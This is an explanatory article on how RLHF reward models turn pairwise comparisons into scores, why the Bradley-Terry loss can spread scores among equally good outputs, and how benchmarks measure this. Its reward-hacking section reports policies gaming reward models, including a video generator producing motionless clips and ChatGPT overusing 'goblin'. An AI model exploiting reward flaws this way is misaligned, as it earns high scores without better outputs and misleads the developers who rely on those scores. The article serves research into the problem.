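# Over-focus on top-scoring samples in reward models, and regularising the score distribution to counter it

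## How reward models turn comparisons into scores, and how those scores are used

A reward model is a neural network that takes in an output of a generative AI model, such as a chatbot's answer or a video clip, and returns a single score meant to predict how much people would prefer that output. Developers train the reward model on human judgements, then use its scores to improve the generating model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers of image and video generators now use it too.

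Some researchers suspect that reward models give a few good outputs much higher scores than others that people judge equally good. A policy trained on such scores learns mostly from those few outputs. To understand how this over-focus could arise, we need to know where the scores come from and how developers use them.

### From comparisons to scores

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but Lambert (2026) argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Some developers ask annotators to rate each output from one to five, but the common practice is to train on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer degrees of preference or a tie, but developers often reduce the reply to one chosen output and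 one rejected output. The chosen output may still be bad, since an annotator shown two wrong answers picks the less wrong one.

Two outputs are harder to compare when they are close in quality. For *SoliReward*, a paper on reward models for video, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label a sample of videos. The annotators agreed 77% of the time when judging one video at a time as pass or fail, but only 55% of the time when choosing between two videos. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs, so neither kind of label is very reliable. The team then collected pass/fail labels and built pairs from them, treating every video that passed as preferred to every video that failed.

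The reward model, the network that learns from these pairs, is usually built from a language model. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the list for the last token reflects everything before it. The model normally uses that list to predict the next token. To get a score instead, developers add a small layer called the scalar head, which multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results.

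For images and video, developers start from a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. Lian and colleagues describe three common ways to get a score from one. Some developers compute the score at the last token, as with text. Others compute it at a special token inserted into the input. Others ask the model whether the video meets some criterion and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Generative reward models write a critique of the output, but according to Wu's *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), plain numbers remain the most common format because they are simple and suit reinforcement learning.

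### The Bradley-Terry loss

Annotators supply choices and the network supplies numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all scalar reward models take it from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a positive strength $p$, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item with twice the strength of its rival wins two times out of three. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

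$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference $r_i - r_j$ is the margin. Training looks for the network weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

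Suppose the reward model gives the chosen video a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The margin is 2, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If both videos had the same score, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Lian and colleagues used 350,000 training pairs, each with one pass video and one fail video.

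Adding 10 to every score gives the two videos 13 and 11, but the margin is still 2, so the probability and the loss are unchanged. Because the loss depends only on differences, the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 alone doesn't show whether an output is acceptable. If the two outputs in each training pair share a prompt, the added constant could even differ from one prompt to the next. The scores of two reward models must therefore be aligned before the models are compared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that the outputs of the untrained policy averaged zero.

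Doubling all the scores, however, changes the predictions. A margin of 2 becomes 4, which raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98. The margin therefore indicates how reliably people are expected to pick one output over the other. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make this explicit by dividing the difference in true quality by a noise parameter β before applying the sigmoid. Noisier annotators have a larger β, so the same difference in quality should produce a smaller margin.

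### Three uses of the scores

Reinforcement learning is the classic use. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of its starting model:

$$r = r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

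Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r_\theta$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, and λ the strength of the penalty. In practice, developers estimate the KL divergence by averaging $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over outputs sampled from the policy. An output that training has made ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, so with λ = 0.1 it loses 0.23 points of reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. Aouad and colleagues instead have the policy maximise reward while keeping its KL divergence below a limit $K$.

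Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that judges each output against its siblings. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy generates a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, and each output gets a group advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

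Four outputs with scores 1, 2, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Each output is weighted by its advantage in training, so the policy becomes more likely to produce the fourth output and less likely to produce the first, while the middle two have no direct effect. Adding a constant to every score in the group, or doubling every score, doesn't change the advantages. The standard version of GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing an output's probability, and it puts the KL penalty in the training loss instead of in the reward. Many video generators turn a given sample of starting noise into a clip by a deterministic process, so video researchers have had to adapt the method by adding new randomness during generation, which lets the policy explore different clips.

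Best-of-N sampling involves no training of the policy at all. The policy generates $N$ outputs for a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r_\theta(x, y_j).$$

When a system samples N outputs and returns the one with the highest score, only the ranking matters. It returns the same output whether the winner leads by 0.01 or by 10. This selection still shifts the distribution of outputs users see, and Gao and colleagues calculate the shift as a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Keeping the best of 16 outputs gives a divergence of about 1.8, and keeping the best of 60,000, the largest number they tried, gives about 10. A related method, rejection sampling, also fine-tunes the policy on the winning outputs.

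### Reward hacking

All three methods search for high scores, but a high score is only a prediction of what people would like. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gets higher scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, without producing better outputs. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *CoRe*. They trained a reward model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, froze it, and then trained the video generator Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B to score well on it. Over 1,000 steps the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but the generated videos became nearly still. Their dynamic degree, a benchmark measure of how much clips move, fell from 68 to 28, and imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2.

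This was the milder of two runs, because the team also kept training the generator on real videos to limit its drift. Without that training, the videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. This happened quickly partly because the reward model in this experiment scored the generator's noisy internal data instead of finished frames, which gave the training signal an unusually direct path into the generator. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar symptoms elsewhere, though, listing blank images, blurry frames and motionless clips among the results of optimising visual generators too hard.

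Chatbots are also affected, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a milder example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them. The words also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting.

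To catch reward hacking, researchers need a second opinion on quality, and asking people again after every round of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues found a cheaper way, which most later experiments on the subject follow. They took a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and let it play the part of the human annotators. Its score is the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept climbing. For best-of-N, the gold reward followed the curve

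$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with annotator noise). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and any optimisation beyond that point makes the outputs worse by the gold standard.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Extra optimisation therefore helps only up to a limit set by $\log M$. Such experiments are cheap to run and exact, but the gold reward is itself a reward model, so they measure how well one model approximates another and miss any flaw that the two share.

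Lian and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the Bradley-Terry loss, which they say lets a reward model score a few good videos far above others that are just as good. They add training pairs of equally good videos to pull those scores together. It is still unsettled whether pairwise training over-rewards a few good outputs and whether constraining the scores helps.

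## Why the pairwise loss lets scores spread among good outputs

When one output beats another every time, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes their scores apart without limit. This explains the large gaps between good and bad outputs, but not the large gaps among good ones. Those most likely arise because a reward model computes scores from features that many outputs share, and some of those features are only loosely related to quality.

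### When one side always wins

Write $z$ for the margin of a training pair. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dz} = -\sigma(-z).$$

The size of this slope determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. The push fades quickly but never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further.

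Disagreement among annotators normally stops the score margin from growing. Suppose annotators compare two outputs ten times and prefer the first one eight times. The eight comparisons it wins push the scores apart, and the two it loses push them together. These effects balance at a margin of log(8/2) ≈ 1.39, where the predicted probability that the first output is preferred is 80%. If the first output wins all ten times, nothing pushes the scores together, so the best-fitting margin is infinite.

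The mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. worked out in 1957 when a set of comparisons has finite best-fitting scores. As Yan (2014) states the condition in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives a graph version, in which we draw an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten and must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

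The condition fails if even one item is unbeaten or winless. Yan's example is the 2008 National Football League season, in which the Detroit Lions won no games. The best-fitting strength for such a team is zero, which puts its score at minus infinity. With pass/fail data, every item violates the condition. In the pairs built by Lian and colleagues, each passing item wins all its comparisons and each failing item loses all of its comparisons.

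Statisticians can keep the scores finite by adding a small number ε to both items' win counts in every pairing. In one of Yan's examples, two items were compared once and the first won. The gap between their scores is 0.4 with ε = 2 and 6.9 with ε = 0.001. The gap depends on ε because the data alone set no upper limit on it.

A reward model's scores can't be set independently, but the same problem arises. The model's scalar head computes a weighted sum of features, so the margin is a weighted sum of the differences between two outputs' features. Fitting those weights is a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes/no outcomes. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use this connection to analyse cases where the estimated probability of a win reaches 0 or 1. Once the weights rank every training pair correctly,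 doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the loss.

When data are scarce, an output can look like a certain winner even if people disagree about it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers an output that people prefer 80% of the time. It wins three comparisons out of three about half the time, and after a single comparison, whichever output won always looks certain to win. If the reward model fitted such data perfectly, the gap between the two outputs' scores would be infinite, and the best policy would never produce the losing output, however strong the KL penalty.

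Infinite gaps follow from a perfect fit, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that real reward models end up underfit, meaning that training stops well short of that. In practice, the gap depends on how long a model trains and how flexible it is. Lian and colleagues trained their reward models for three epochs. On videos from unfamiliar generators, judged for physical plausibility and deformed subjects, the average score margin between passes and fails was 2.95 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 5.51 for one with 8 billion. Their training settings also list a "reward margin" of 3.0 that doesn't appear in the published loss, so part of these margins may be deliberate.

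### No training pair contains two good outputs

A growing gap between passes and fails doesn't by itself spread the passes' scores apart. But Lian and colleagues argue that nothing prevents them from spreading, because the loss doesn't constrain how scores are distributed among passes. No training pair contains two passes, so the difference between two passes' scores never appears in the loss.

The fails still link the passes indirectly, though. If two passes score 1 and 3 and each is paired with the same fail, which scores 0, the push is σ(−1) = 0.27 on the first pass and σ(−3) = 0.05 on the second, so the lower one rises almost six times as fast. With the fail's score fixed at 0, a step size of 1, and pass scores that can each be adjusted freely, the gap of 2 shrinks to about 0.2 after 100 steps and about 0.02 after 1,000.

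The loss curve is convex, so raising a small margin reduces the loss more than raising a large one by the same amount. With the fail at 0, the average loss is 0.18 when two passes score 1 and 3, and 0.13 when both score 2. If all the passes faced the same fails and each could have its own score, the loss for any given average score would be lowest when their scores were equal. The plain loss would therefore slowly even out their scores without any tied pairs.

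The missing comparisons can only be part of the explanation. The network also computes every score with the same weights, so raising the score of one passing output raises the scores of similar outputs, including some that fail. The network may therefore be unable to give all passing outputs the same score.

Lian and colleagues include this step in their account. They suggest that some passes have "shortcut features", which help the reward model distinguish passes from fails but aren't what people value, and that these passes receive disproportionately high scores. They measured the spread during training of the video generator, and the plain reward model gave top-ranked videos larger group advantages than a reward model trained with win-tie pairs did. The shortcut explanation remains a conjecture because they don't name a particular feature or test for one.

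### An invented example with one shortcut

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a shortcut could separate equally good outputs. Suppose a reward model recognises quality and gives every pass video 2 points and every fail video 0. Golden evening light, which makes a video neither better nor worse, appears in 50% of the passes and 10% of the fails, perhaps because it is more common in landscape scenes, where the generator makes fewer mistakes. The model only has to learn the weight $w$, the number of points that golden light adds to a score.

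If we pair every pass with every fail, we get these margins:

| Golden light in the pass | Golden light in the fail | Share of pairs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 45% | 2 + w |
| No | Yes | 5% | 2 − w |
| Same in both | Same in both | 50% | 2 |

Raising $w$ helps in 45% of pairs and hurts in 5%. The best weight is the one at which the two pushes balance:

$$0.45\,\sigma(-2-w) = 0.05\,\sigma(-2+w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 1.28.$$

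A pass with golden light now scores 3.28, and an equally good pass without it scores 2. Fails score 1.28 with golden light and 0 without it. The average loss has fallen from 0.127 to 0.100, so training pushes the model towards the shortcut. Every pass still scores above every fail, so ranking accuracy stays at 100% and a developer who checked only accuracy would not detect the shortcut.

Better recognition of quality doesn't remove the shortcut either. If quality were worth 4 points instead of 2, the best weight would be 1.12, and it never falls below log 3 (about 1.10) however many points quality is worth. The pushes on both kinds of pair become tiny, but the pairs that favour golden light still outnumber the others nine to one. So the gap between passes and fails can keep growing while the spread among passes stays almost the same. Adding tied pairs of passes would lower the weight, since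 half of them would have golden light on only one side.

The model in the example can't treat golden light differently in good and bad videos. A large network could learn to ignore it in good ones, which would lower the loss further because the loss is convex. The calculation can't show how far a real reward model learns to do this before training stops, so that has to be measured.

Pairing videos from different prompts may add more shortcuts of this kind. If requests for landscapes produce passes more often than requests for gymnastics, the prompt's subject helps to predict the label. When both videos in a pair come from the same prompt, the subject cancels out. Lian and colleagues found almost equal accuracy on unfamiliar videos with the two ways of pairing, 79.5% across prompts and 79.2% within them. As the example shows, though, two models with equal accuracy could still spread the scores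 of passing videos differently. GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt, so a bonus that depended on the prompt alone would do no harm.

### How the gaps grow inside the network

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the source of large scores in the network's internal features. They write $h$ for the hidden state, the last token's list of numbers, and $W$ for the scalar head's list of weights, and they split the score into three factors:

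$$r = \lVert W\rVert \cdot \lVert h\rVert \cdot \cos\psi.$$

The bars denote the norm, or length, of each list treated as a vector, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. A score can grow because either vector gets longer or because the angle shrinks.

The head's norm turns out to contribute little. Developers usually start it near 1, and Hong and colleagues found it still close to 1 after training in four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. They explain this with the size of the training signal that reaches the head, which is

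$$\sigma(-\Delta r)\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert,$$

where Δr is the margin. Early in training the two hidden states are very similar, so the second factor is small. Later the margin is large, so the first factor is small. The head never receives a strong signal for long.

The margin therefore has to grow through the hidden states. Hong and colleagues tracked the length of the difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states in two 3-billion-parameter models over one pass through the training data. The mean and variance of this length both rose steadily. The distribution also became more skewed to the right, with moderate differences for most pairs and very large ones for a few.

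Hong and colleagues hypothesise that growing variation in the norm of the hidden state is a major cause of reward models failing on unfamiliar data. They tested this by changing the loss. A version that pushed margins up even harder was consistently less accurate than the plain loss, while one that stopped pushing once the margin reached a set size sometimes did better than the plain loss on answers from unfamiliar models. Both results fit the hypothesis. A third version, which divided out the size of the scores, did worse than the plain loss everywhere, so size seems to carry some useful information. Their remedy, a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch centred on zero, did best.

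However, the norm of the hidden state probably accounts for little of the spread in scores. In the plots for Qwen2.5-3B, the norms lie between about 174 and 186. With the angle held fixed, moving across that range would change a score by only about 7%. Most of the difference between scores must come from the angle, and so from which features an output has. The growing differences between hidden states are better evidence for over-focus than the variation in norms, but they too are measured between chosen and rejected answers, so they don't show how far apart two equally good answers lie.

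Another measurement in the same paper fits the idea that a few shared features account for much of the score. The effective rank of a set of hidden states is roughly the number of independent directions they use. Hong and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with the plain loss had an effective rank of 23 on its training data and 34 on a separate benchmark. A model trained with their penalty had a rank of 33 on the same training data, so the data alone doesn't explain the rank of 23. But the plain model was another team's published model, so other differences in training could have contributed.

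### Rarely compared outputs

Ordinary preference data can lead a reward model to score equally good outputs differently, even without a shortcut. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first output with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons include both wins and losses for the first output, which keeps the gap between the first two scores close to its true value of 1.

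The single comparison has no such mixture. The first output wins it with probability 0.73, which makes the third output's best-fitting score minus infinity. The third output wins with probability 0.27, which makes its best-fitting score plus infinity, and a policy trained on the scores would then settle on it even though its true reward is 0. In both cases the gap between the second and third outputs is infinite, although they are equally good.

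Zhu and colleagues prove a general version. For any number of comparisons above 500 and any gap, however large, there is a three-output problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores predict new comparisons worse than the true scores do by at least that gap. The proof uses a problem built to be difficult, and each output has its own free score. Large preference datasets still resemble it in one respect, because they contain huge numbers of different outputs with few comparisons for each.

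They then trained reward models with up to 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger gold reward model. With the plain loss, predictions on held-out pairs started getting worse after one or two passes through the data. When they softened the labels after each pass, moving each one towards the model's own predicted probability, the predictions kept improving. A policy trained on scores from the softened-label model also kept gaining gold reward, whereas one trained on scores from the plain-loss model began to lose it within a few thousand steps. These results support the view that treating every recorded choice as certain is harmful. The experiment didn't separate outputs by how often they appeared, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rare comparisons.

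Stopping early helps for a related reason. Zhu and colleagues show that if all outputs start with equal scores, the first training step changes each score in proportion to the output's wins minus its losses. The score of an output that appears once can change only a little, so one lucky win can't give it the top score. In pass/fail pairs, a pass never loses, so a pass that appears in six pairs gets six times the initial score increase of an equally good pass that appears in one. Lian and colleagues drew their 350,000 pairs at random from about 250,000 videos, or roughly three appearances per video, so some passes must have appeared much more often than others. Shared weights in a network would blur this effect, and its size in practice is unknown.

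### Larger margins by design

Developers have sometimes increased the margins deliberately. When Meta trained the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. Meta added this information to the loss as a required lead $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

In the stronger of two versions, the required lead $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for nearly equal pairs. When the preferred answer in a "significantly better" pair already scores 3 higher, the plain loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.05. Adding the required lead raises this to 0.5, the same push the plain loss gives two answers with equal scores.

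Accuracy on the helpfulness test set rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. It rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest preferences and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the nearly equal pairs. The distribution of scores changed much more, as scores moved towards the extremes and split into two groups. The split was sharper with the larger lead. Meta's developers warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such shifts.

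The Llama 2 result shows that changing the loss can change the distribution of scores with little effect on accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the spread among equally good answers, because splitting the scores into two groups widens the gap between good and bad answers and could bring scores within each group closer together.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that more accurate reward models had broader, flatter distributions of margins, and argues that a reward model should give markedly different scores to answers with different characteristics. But answers can differ in their characteristics without differing in quality. In the golden-light example, the shortcut also broadens the margins, from a uniform 2 to a range of 0.72 to 3.28, without improving the ranking.

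Scores can also form two groups without a required lead. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) generated 1,024 answers to each of nine school mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model. For each problem, the scores formed two overlapping bell curves with different centres and widths, and two other reward models produced the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss is responsible, because it trains the model to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. However, mathematics answers are either right or wrong, so two groups might appear under any loss that tracked correctness. Scores also vary within the upper group. If all its answers are right and equally well explained, this variation is spread among equally good outputs, but if some are wrong or badly explained, part of it reflects real differences in quality.

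## Measuring how differently equally good outputs are scored

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. It misses shortcuts like the one in the golden-light example because every test pair has a preferred output, so the test never compares two equally good outputs.

The leaderboard for RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models of text, counts a win whenever a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so it doesn't measure how differently the model scores equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reward models win 94% of the time, but argues that many of them are oversensitive, meaning that they score equally good answers differently.

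### Two measures in place of accuracy

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality levels, and that answers on the same level are equally good. Writing $u$ for the level and $r$ for the score, they define discriminative ability and specificity as

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

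Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than the tolerance ε. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

The tolerance is needed because scores with many decimal places are almost never exactly equal, so at ε = 0 nearly every reward model has a specificity of about zero. Raising ε lets more equally good answers count as tied, but it also makes it harder for a better answer to count as better. Neither measure is informative alone, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would have perfect specificity and no discriminative ability.

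If a test set did include ties, accuracy would be the average of the two measures at ε = 0, weighted by the shares of tied and unequal pairs. Suppose a third of the pairs are ties. A reward model that ranks all the unequal pairs correctly but never gives two answers the same score would be 67% accurate. Removing the ties would raise its accuracy to 100%.

### Why perfect ranking is not enough

To see how oversensitive a perfect ranker can be, Viswanathan and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an error:

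$$r = s\,u + d + \eta.$$

Here $s$ is the number of points one quality level is worth, $d$ is a constant, and η is an error that varies from answer to answer and is assumed to be uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2. If one level is worth 10 points, bad answers might score between −5 and 5 and good ones between 5 and 15. Every good answer then scores higher than every bad one, but two good answers can differ by almost 10 points, and they differ by 3.3 on average.

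The two measures follow from a little geometry. Measure ε in units of $s$, so that a tolerance of 0.1 means 1 point in the example, and plot the errors of two answers as a point in a square with sides of length 1. For equally good answers, the points where the errors differ by more than ε form two triangles in opposite corners, each with two sides of length 1 − ε. Their combined area is (1 − ε)², which leaves

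$$\mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon).$$

For answers one level apart, the better one fails to lead by more than ε only if the errors cancel most of its advantage. Those points form a single triangle with two sides of length ε, so

$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

Answers more than one level apart are easier to separate. The table shows how the two measures trade off for adjacent levels:

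| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |

The average is ½ + ε − ¾ε². The highest value any tolerance can give is 5/6 (about 83%), at ε = 2/3, even though this reward model never ranks an unequal pair wrongly.

The limit of 5/6 depends on errors large enough to fill the gap between quality levels. If the errors were half as large, good answers would score between 7.5 and 12.5 and bad ones between −2.5 and 2.5. A tolerance of 5 points would then separate the two kinds of pair perfectly.

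Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors. When the errors' standard deviation is a quarter of the gap between levels, the reward model ranks 99.8% of unequal pairs correctly, but at ε = 0.1 it treats only 22% of equal pairs as tied. As the errors shrink further, this oversensitivity disappears. A reward model can therefore be highly accurate and still severely oversensitive in theory, but the size of the errors in real reward models has to be measured.

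### A question with six right answers

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They scored six correct names and two wrong ones with two openly available reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, which use very different scales. These are the scores for five of the correct names and both wrong ones:

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
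|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Skywork V1 scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah, though both names answer the question. It also scores Strýcová and Hsieh 6.5 points apart, even though they won the same title as partners. Some people who ask about Wimbledon winners probably mean the singles, which might justify part of the first gap but not the second.

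Pairing each of the six correct names with each of the two wrong ones gives 12 unequal pairs. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 gets ten of them right, for a discriminative ability of 83.3%. Both failures involve Farah, a correct name that scores below Sock and leads Hingis by 2.6 points, which is within the tolerance. Specificity at the same tolerance is 25%. ArmoRM does worse on both measures at a tolerance of 0.008, with a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7%.

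### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

For a larger test, Viswanathan and colleagues used *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which already contained questions of this kind. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The other 1,763 prompts each have one right answer and three wrong ones.

The Ties score has two parts. The accuracy part is the share of prompts for which every right answer outscores every wrong one. The margin part compares two gaps, and a reward model passes on a prompt if

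$$r_{\text{lowest right}} - r_{\text{highest wrong}} > r_{\text{highest right}} - r_{\text{lowest right}}.$$

Viswanathan and colleagues give the weights as 60% for accuracy and 40% for margin. Malik and colleagues included the margin so that reinforcement learning would push more strongly towards correct answers than towards a narrower range of correct answers.

The golden-light reward model would pass the accuracy part and fail the margin part. It scores good outputs 3.28 or 2 and bad outputs 1.28 or 0, so the gap between good and bad outputs is 0.72, while the gap among good outputs is 1.28. If quality were worth 4 points instead of 2, these gaps would be 2.88 and 1.12, and the model would pass both parts even though the spread among good outputs would hardly have changed.

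The margin part therefore tests relative spread, and Viswanathan and colleagues object that it allows considerable oversensitivity. This objection matters most when all of a policy's outputs for a prompt are acceptable. GRPO divides score differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so even a small spread among equally good outputs produces advantages as large as those from a wide spread.

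### What the measurements show

Viswanathan and colleagues applied both sets of measures to four popular reward models. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread among all answers to that prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Ties accuracy | Ties margin | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% | 80.2 |
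| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% | 71.4 |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% | 49.4 |

All four separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, yet in more than half of the pairs of equally good answers, the two scores differ by more than the tolerance. A specificity of 42% is roughly what we would see if the scores of equally good answers were spread evenly over 42% of the prompt's full score range.

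These figures probably overstate the problem for good answers, because specificity also counts pairs of wrong answers and treats them all as equally bad. "Pink" is arguably a better attempt at a rainbow colour than "Tuesday", so a reward model that scored them differently would get a lower specificity for making a reasonable distinction. The margin part measures only the spread among right answers, and three of the four models still fail it on more than half of the prompts. All the questions have short answers, so it is unknown how far the result applies to essays or videos. For video, Lian and colleagues examined histograms of scores instead.

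Other reward models do better on Ties. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model used as a judge, had the highest Ties score, 90.6. Judges that rate answers from one to ten tend to give several answers the same rating. This helps when the answers are equally good, but becomes score clustering when they differ in quality.

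Small reward models still do very badly on Ties. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) reports scores of 5.5 and 6.1 for ordinary reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Scores this low mean the models rarely rank all the right answers above all the wrong ones, so the results reveal little about how differently the models score equally good answers. The database entry for Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

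Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and their results complicate the case against that loss. The best models for each combination of starting model and training data had Ties scores from 49.1 to 88.3, the highest from a model with 70 billion parameters. Even with perfect accuracy, that model would have needed to pass the margin part on about 71% of prompts to score 88.3. The plain loss can therefore produce a reward model that usually gives right answers similar scores, at least relative to their lead over wrong ones.

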